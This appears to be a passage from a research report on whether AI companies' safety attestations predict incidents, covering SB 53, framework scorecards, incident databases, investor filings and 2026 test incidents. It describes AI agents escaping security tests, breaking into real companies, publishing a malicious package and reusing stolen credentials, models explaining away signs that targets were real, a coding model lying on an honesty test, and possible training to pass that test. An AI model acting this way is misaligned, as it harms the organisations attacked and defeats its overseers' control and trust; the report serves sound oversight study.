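That last change leaves large gaps. The categories for stolen model weights and for loss of control of a model require a report only if the event causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law didn't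 cover a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Even the incidents that companies do report will be of limited use to researchers. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals. Researchers therefore won't be able to compare each company's statements with its incidents, as insurers can for their own customers. State officials will have the companies' names and could make the comparison.

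*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing such laws, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the power to verify their claims. So far, oversight relies much more on trust than on verification. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

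Other states have followed California anyway. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of these models. By December 2026, California's attorney general and a state senator had gone further and introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

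### How much companies have promised

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to stop employees from stealing its model. As evidence, it might publish a description of who can reach the weights and how it monitors them. The company may still not do what these documents describe. For example, a former employee may know that their password still works, which a reader of both documents might not learn. Studies of AI companies measure promises and published evidence much more often than what the companies did.

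Stelling and colleagues scored the promises in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. A framework that never mentions a criterion gets 0%, one that partially addresses it gets 25%, and one that meets the highest possible standard gets 100%. Firm commitments score better than phrases such as "we may consider".

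Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Hardly any companies committed to looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified yet.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since aviation has had decades to develop its practices. But a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the highest-scoring passage on each criterion from the existing frameworks. The gap is largest for governance, where the best passages would earn 75% and the median is 20%. Technical uncertainty does little to excuse that gap, since steps like appointing a risk officer don't require a scientific breakthrough.

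These scores depend on judgement, though at least three researchers were involved and they published their reasoning for all 780. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but a company has an obvious advantage if the organisation that scores its framework also helped write it.

A good score is weak evidence that the promised process is sound. A company can define a danger threshold clearly but set it so high that no model ever reaches it, or it can ignore the threshold. The elected leaders and regulators who read these frameworks need to know about both problems, which the score doesn't measure.

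### How much they have shown

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

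The average company had public evidence for 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. If so, a high score doesn't necessarily mean the commitments changed anything.

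The worst result was for the security of model weights, at 17%. Eleven companies had no public evidence at all for its three indicators, and none had evidence for all three. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports fit 17%.)

Some of the high scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% for watermarking audio and images, largely because those that don't generate either got full marks automatically. Palantir, which appears to be one of them, scored 11 out of 30 (37%), and four of those points were for watermarking. Excluding the four watermarking indicators would lower its score to 27%. Every company also got a point for taking part in an information-sharing forum because all 16 had joined the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything useful with it.

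### When a low score only means silence

A company that protects its weights very well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, the same as a company that doesn't protect them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the companies never promised to publish evidence, apart from one commitment on public reporting. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret, because a detailed description could help a thief.

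A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when most companies that have it would say so. Suppose 60% of companies have a programme to detect insider threats, but only a quarter of those say so publicly. The average score will be 15%, and a silent company will still have about a 53% chance of having the programme. If instead 60% of companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws in their AI, and 95% of those advertise it, a silent company has only about a 7% chance of running one.

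The two cases resemble two of the lowest-scoring commitments. The 17% score for weight security may greatly understate what companies do, and it may also be unfair to companies that largely don't develop their own models. The 34% score for third-party reporting, which is mostly about bug bounties, is more damning. Eight companies scored zero on it, and a secret bounty is nearly useless because outsiders can't respond to an offer they don't know about.

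Stelling and colleagues face the same problem because they read only the frameworks. Their scores will be too low for a company with careful staff and a thin framework, and too high for one that ignores an impressive framework. They give xAI as an example of the second case. It released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

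### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to cover promises, evidence and practice together. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from their own publications, news reports, tests by other organisations and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies in whichever of six areas they knew about. The areas had 37 indicators in total, but each expert decided how much weight to give each one. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the area grades.

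Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−. The other three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. Some differences in grade reflect only small differences in score. OpenAI's average of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, the grade it had received six months earlier.

The table compares the index with the other two studies for the companies that appear in more than one of them.

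| Company | Evidence for White House commitments | Framework score | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |

The first two columns rank the eight companies they share similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This could reflect real differences in how seriously the companies take safety. It could also reflect which companies have more people to write documents, because both studies relied on documents that the companies wrote.

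The index draws on wider sources, but companies also score higher on it for being open. The four companies that didn't answer its survey, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, also got the four lowest grades. Their silence is probably a bad sign, because companies with poor practices have less to gain from answering. But silence also lowers the grade directly, because answering is one of the indicators and the experts had less information about companies that didn't answer. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, and that it had to assume companies' official reports were true.

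Mistral objects to the index for a different reason. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the approach penalises developers who release their models' weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about controls on how people use a model, but a weaker excuse for not publishing a safety framework, especially as Mistral had promised one in Seoul. Axios also notes that several of the graders have campaigned over the dangers of advanced AI. A panel less worried about those dangers would probably have given higher grades, though it might still have ranked the companies in the same order.

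The index is also hard to use for predicting incidents, because one of its 37 indicators is the company's record of major safety incidents and its response to them. If the grades matched companies' past incidents, this would partly be because the experts already knew about them.

### What outsiders know about actual practice

Direct evidence of what companies do is scarce. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had unusual access to several developers. It told Congress that many of these developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain those models, according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. A company that relies on AI systems in this way could truthfully promise "monitoring" in its safety framework, but some readers would assume that a person does it.

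Lawsuits may eventually reveal more. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack and similar incidents. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, OpenAI's public statements did not accurately describe its practice, even though it scored at or near the top in all three studies.

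The complaint relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and its title page doesn't cite SB 53. So a false safety claim can have legal consequences even where no AI law covers it. But the case also suggests that such claims are hard to check. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI, as the California Department of Justice announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers can't get a full list of incidents, a customer or insurer probably can't either.

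### Weakened and disputed commitments

A company can also change its promise or dispute what the promise meant. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes such cases at four developers. She wrote it for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, so it is a critic's account, but it includes the companies' replies.

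In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, this classification required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but also said it had no robust way to test for this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

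OpenAI's reply would be more convincing if the company had clarified the wording before it had a model to release. Its admission about testing also matters, because a company that can't reliably measure the ability that triggers a safeguard can decide case by case whether the safeguard applies. No independent body existed to settle the dispute before the release.

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher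 suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. Google may well have done the tests, but nobody outside the company could have confirmed that from what it had published when people started using the model.

Of the four, xAI had the clearest rule. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just within the limit. The lower rate could reflect real progress, luck, or training the model until it passed this particular test. Clear numerical limits make violations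 easier for outsiders to spot, which may be why so few companies set them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ranked first in SaferAI's assessment, had committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. Anthropic openly dropped that commitment in Version 3.0, released in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure.

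Karnofsky's argument deserves serious consideration, even though he is defending a weaker policy. A company's statements about danger are less trustworthy when admitting that a model is dangerous would cost it billions of dollars. Dropping the promise to pause reduces that pressure, so Anthropic's evaluations may have become more believable while its policy became less protective. A company that drops a promise it wouldn't have kept also makes its remaining promises a more accurate guide to its behaviour, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have kept this one.

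Anthropic also has two safety documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate framework that it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. SaferAI scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive, so Anthropic's top score of 34% does not apply to the framework it published to comply with the law. Anthropic has since replaced the version of the policy that SaferAI scored.

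The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and that some companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. SB 53 doesn't prevent this. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, and after that it has to follow only the new version. Anyone comparing a company's promises with its later incidents therefore has to record which version was in force at the time of each incident.

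### Employers and New York City's hiring law

Companies that use AI make attestations too, and under New York City's law on hiring algorithms they decide for themselves whether they have to. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion decisions. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use can count as a separate violation.

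The test compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 20% of women and 25% of men, the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 25, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these postings at 391 employers. The students found audit results at 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates at 13 (3.3%). The employers without postings may not be breaking the law. An employer that doesn't use such a tool has nothing to post, and one that does can decide that the law doesn't apply because a human makes the real decision. Wright and colleagues call a missing audit "null compliance" rather than a violation, because nobody outside the company can tell whether it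 is obeying the law.

Nearly all the audits that employers did post had impact ratios above 0.8. The tools might be that fair, but an employer with an embarrassing result could also stop using the tool, or decide the law doesn't cover it, and post nothing. A reader who sees only the published audits can't tell how many audits had bad results, even if every published number is correct.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city enforced the law. The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be violations, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty as the agency about which tools the law covers, but the size of the gap suggests that the agency missed many cases.

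The agency also relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received only two about these tools in the law's first two years. Job applicants can't easily complain, because those who are rejected automatically usually don't know that software made the decision. The violation may itself be the employer's failure to post the notice that would have told them.

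## AI companies' statements set against recorded AI incidents

People who can't inspect an AI company can still compare its safety statements with later incidents. Cyber insurers do this by matching companies' questionnaire answers with their claims. AI researchers have no claims data, so they use a few public incident databases that rely mostly on news stories.

### How incident databases are built

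Three databases supply most of the data. The AI Incident Database takes reports from journalists, researchers and the public, and volunteer editors group them into incidents. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also has human curators. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports into events. It also includes hazards, which are dangers that haven't yet harmed anyone.

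Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the three databases. They dropped OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had not contributed to the harm, merged duplicates, and counted an episode and any later lawsuits as one incident. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, with 6,129 from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases together. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, took 9,705 entries from the same three sources, each represented by one news article. The two datasets may hold different events despite their similar totals.

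Even totals from the same database can differ. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, counted 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database in January 2025. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, extracted 1,130 from the same database for the period up to December 2024. The most likely explanation is that editors added older cases between the two counts. If so, the most recent year in the database will usually look safer than it was, because some of its incidents have yet to be added.

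A single entry can also represent one person or thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which American users sought help with thoughts of suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the 12 concerned individuals, three reported safety tests, and three were composites, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. That statement presumably accounts for most of the increase, so a company can make the record look thousands of times worse by publishing figures about its own problems.

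### What the counts leave out

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

Suppose one developer has 500 million users and causes one incident per million users a year, and the press reports half of them. Another has 10 million users and causes five incidents per million a year, and the press reports a fifth of them. The databases will list 250 incidents a year for the first developer and 10 for the second, although the second causes five times as many incidents per user.

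To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how much people use each system, which companies rarely publish. The share of incidents that reach the databases is even harder to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or diffuse harm. In the data that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings, the company itself reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

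A third gap is that the severity of incidents is hard to measure. An analyst who counts a rude chatbot reply and a fatal car crash as one incident each will learn little about safety, but severity ratings aren't reliable either. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of 10 incidents and rated how serious each was for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The tracker uses AI models to rate incidents because there are too many for people to read. Several models agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers agreed so little on severity that this is weak evidence that the models rate it reliably.

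Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid these problems by studying trends in one kind of harm at a time, since a bias that stays constant from year to year cancels out. They don't classify a trend if the top of the plausible range for a figure is more than 100 times the bottom. This is a sensible way to tell whether a type of harm is growing, but it doesn't help much with ranking companies, because the biases differ between companies as well as over time.

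The databases also don't reliably show whether companies change their practices after an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues sorted the responses that news articles reported after incidents, which included new controls, lawsuits, compensation and denials. They stress that a reported response may be only an announcement, and that they didn't verify whether anyone carried it out.

### Reports under the new laws

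Laws that require incident reporting were meant to produce better data, but the public hasn't seen any of it yet. California appears to have published nothing about the reports it has received under SB 53, and New York's law isn't in force. In the EU, companies report to the AI Office or to national authorities, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has a mandate to combine those reports or share them with the public.

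California's anonymised totals, due from January 2027, will have large gaps, because the law didn't even cover OpenAI's July cyberattack. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local. The exemption from public records requests also covers companies' assessments of the models they use internally and whistleblower reports from employees, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Outsiders can't use those documents to fill the gaps.

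Other states will probably miss the same events. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically. They also point out that a company has to report some events only if they show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk, but often nobody can tell whether an event meets that test without the information a report would contain. The report itself needs little more than a date and a short summary.

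### Warnings to investors

Companies listed in America have warned investors about AI risks for years, and they can be sued if the warnings are misleading. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one AI incident. They used AI models to sort both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and checked samples against human judgement. They then looked at whether each company had warned of the relevant type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

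In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet didn't warn investors about that type of risk before or afterwards.

For 1,901 incidents, the company had filings both before and after the event:

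| | Warned before the incident | Did not warn before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Did not disclose afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company never disclosed. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Among the 13 companies that had both kinds of incidents, the gap in earlier warnings was still 52 percentage points, so differences between companies don't fully explain it.

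Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. A car maker whose driver-assistance system causes a crash can expect a lawsuit, but no particular person can sue over damage to public debate. That explanation fits the pattern, although the study covered only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

The matching criteria were lenient toward the companies. A general sentence about the dangers of AI could count as a warning if it covered the right type of risk, and almost half of the valid matches relied on such a sentence. Even if a warning about any AI harm had counted as a match for any incident, 26% of the incidents would have had no match. The figures also leave out most of the relevant private companies. OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any publicly traded company except Alphabet.

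Warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents whose type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and the share of America's 500 largest listed companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Filings now cover more of what can go wrong, but they may have become less useful for telling which companies are likely to have incidents. Cybersecurity warnings lost much of their value as a signal once nearly every company gave one.

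### Why the filings can't show whether attestations predict incidents

The study tests companies' warnings about risks rather than their claims about safeguards. Tesla had warned about the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly because it had long told investors that its driver-assistance features might be involved in accidents. This is a good record of candour, but it isn't evidence about Tesla's safeguards.

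The study also starts from incidents and looks back, so it can't yield a relative risk. It shows that companies had warned in advance of about 45% of the incidents. To find out whether a warning goes with more incidents or fewer, one also needs to know how common warnings were where nothing went wrong. Let w be the share of all pairs of a company and a type of risk in which the company had given a warning, whether or not an incident followed. Then:

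relative risk for warned pairs = (0.45 ÷ w) ÷ (0.55 ÷ (1 − w))

| Share of pairs with a warning (w) | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3.3 |
| 45% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 0.35 |

The 45% figure is therefore consistent with warnings being associated with three times as many incidents, no difference, or about a third as many. The researchers have released their data, which might make it possible to estimate w for the companies in the study. But the study includes only companies that had an incident, so a proper comparison would also need companies that had none.

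### Model cards and bug reports

Rao and colleagues compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers describe in model cards. They downloaded 461,181 cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks, and in most of those the developer had left the template's placeholder text unchanged. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with unique risk sections.

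Developers' model cards emphasized different risks from those that reached the news. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked videos, made up 4% of the risks on model cards but 22% of recorded incidents. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks on cards and 27% of incidents.

A model card may therefore be a poor guide to what people will do with a model. But Rao and colleagues compared the overall mix of risks with the overall mix of incidents, not each developer's card with that developer's incident record. Hobbyists wrote many of the cards, while large companies built many of the systems in the news. Journalists may also be more likely to report a faked video of a politician than a biased translation tool. The data end in early 2025, so developers may have improved since then.

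Piao and colleagues studied how 264 AI vendors accept reports of security flaws, a practice that outsiders can at least partly verify. They found neither a policy nor a contact address for 36% of the vendors, and only 18% of vendors mentioned AI in their policies. They then compared the policies with 320 incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of publicly reported incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems under their policies.

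That mismatch isn't necessarily negligent. OpenAI excluded harmful and inaccurate output from its rewards programme on the grounds that a single patch can't fix it, and gave users another way to report it. Still, a customer who reads that a vendor "rewards researchers for reporting vulnerabilities" should not assume that the rewards cover the problems most likely to make the news.

The study can't show whether vendors with better policies have fewer incidents. Google, Microsoft and Meta have some of the most detailed policies, yet Google came up most often in discrimination cases and Meta in safety failure cases, probably because billions of people use their products.

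### Why nobody has run the direct test

No study appears to compare AI incident rates between companies that attest to a safety practice and companies that don't. The three comparisons above come closest. Allmendinger and colleagues mention no such study in their review of earlier research, although they cite work on how companies' filings and share prices change after incidents.

For developers of the most capable models, the main obstacle is that there are so few. Suppose a researcher ranked the nine companies in the AI Safety Index by grade and by incident rate, and calculated the rank correlation:

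ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks, Σd² is the sum of the squared differences, and n is the number of companies. With nine companies, the formula becomes 1 − Σd² ÷ 120. If grades and incidents were unrelated, all 362,880 possible orderings would be equally likely. A correlation must reach about 0.7, positive or negative, for chance to produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. At +0.7, a company's two ranks typically differ by no more than about two places.

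Few relationships in this field are that strong. If the true correlation were 0.4, a researcher would need data on about 50 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Another year of data wouldn't add any companies, and the same nine would probably have similar grades and numbers of users.

A correlation based on raw incident counts might even have the wrong sign, with higher grades going with more incidents. Alphabet has the most recorded incidents, OpenAI comes next, and Anthropic is among the private companies with the most. Those three also got the index's highest grades. They have many users and get close attention from journalists, so the correlation would be weak evidence about whether good grades go with safe products.

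Companies that deploy AI are far more numerous, but each one's chance of a serious incident in a given year is probably small. Suppose that 1.5% of firms that don't attest to a practice have an incident each year. Suppose also that the relative risk is 1.4, about what Marsh McLennan found for firms without multi-factor authentication everywhere. Firms that attest then have a rate of 1.5% ÷ 1.4, or 1.07%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of firms needed in each group is:

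n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.01478 + 0.01060) ÷ 0.00429² ≈ 10,800

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. A study with roughly 11,000 firms in each group would compare about 162 incidents with 116.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that half of all firms attest and that they do so accurately. If 95% attested, the study would need about 130,000 firms in total. If random misreporting halved the observed gap, each group would need about 43,000 firms. Following the same firms for five years would cut the original estimate to about 2,200 per group, but few firms would still be using the same AI at the end.

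These numbers aren't impossible, since American insurers have more than four million cyber policies in force. But someone would have to ask all those firms the same questions about AI and then record their AI incidents consistently.

### Security tests that reached real companies

A few well-documented incidents can show how a company's statements relate to what went wrong, though they are too few to estimate a rate. In the summer of 2026, several developers found that models they were testing had broken into real organisations.

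Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI said the attack came from its own agents, which had escaped from a security test, as Arnold and Llerena recount. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what Anthropic found.

In each case, Anthropic had asked a version of its Claude model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

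Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

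Meta disclosed a similar break-in within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real systems during tests.

### What the companies had said

In 2023, Anthropic, Google and Meta promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities. They were keeping that promise when these incidents happened, and the tests gave the models the opportunity to do harm. All three companies could have truthfully answered yes to a questionnaire asking whether they tested their models' hacking skills before release.

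Anthropic might well also have answered yes to a better question, whether the test machines were offline, because it believed they were. A penalty for lying can't prevent an honest error like this. Someone had to check the connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that proper checks before the tests, or live monitoring during them, could have exposed the problem sooner.

Anthropic's statements about its models were also incomplete. It had described milder forms of the same behaviour in documents published with earlier models. In September it admitted that it had found no warning of anything this serious in its pre-release audits. It had never tried a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real.

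Anthropic's first account of the incidents also needed correcting. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they believed everything was simulated. On 9 September it revised this view after more thorough tests, having found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that its targets were real, it mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

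The September account also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

### Failed assurance or better detection

These events can be read as a failure of the companies' safety assurances. Anthropic had repeatedly described its testing as careful, but it did not know that its test machines were connected to the internet. Its models attacked real organisations as early as January, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed until July. At least two of the victims hadn't noticed either. The review began only after OpenAI's disclosure, so without the attack on Hugging Face the incidents might still be unknown.

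These incidents may instead be public because Anthropic looked for them and disclosed them. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose, and so fewer incidents on record. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Within four days it had notified the organisations it could reach, and it published an account three days after that. Mission Local reports that California's reporting law didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic or Meta.

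Both readings are largely right. The incidents are strong evidence that Anthropic's controls were worse than it thought, but weak evidence that they were worse than other developers', because detection bias is severe here. Suppose two developers each have five break-ins. If one has an 80% chance of detecting each break-in and the other has a 10% chance, the first will find four on average, while the second has a 59% chance of finding none.

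Developers would be easier to compare if they published how many test runs they had searched. Anthropic's first review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Such rates would have to be compared carefully, because some companies run riskier tests than others and a search can miss cases, as Anthropic's first one did. But publishing them would at least show whether a developer that reported no break-ins had searched for any.

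Incidents that outsiders notice first are also useful, because records of them depend less on the developer's candour. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to an earlier attack on a German website, which the company hadn't disclosed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain its actions.

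Independent investigations could also help, but so far their terms differ too much to compare the results fairly. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to an 18-day period, and both groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic than at OpenAI, the reason may be that Anthropic gave it broader access.

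## Penalties, audits and insurance terms that could make attestations more informative

METR could investigate OpenAI and Anthropic only on terms that each company had agreed to. Regulators and insurers have more power. Between them, they can fine companies for false statements, send in auditors, ask harder questions and refuse to pay claims. Each of these measures makes a false or careless attestation riskier for the company, but most work less well for AI than for the industries where they began.

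### Fines compared with the gain from lying

A fine deters a lie only if it exceeds the gain from lying divided by the chance of detection. American AI laws set fines far below this level. Under SB 53, a developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for making a prohibited statement, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

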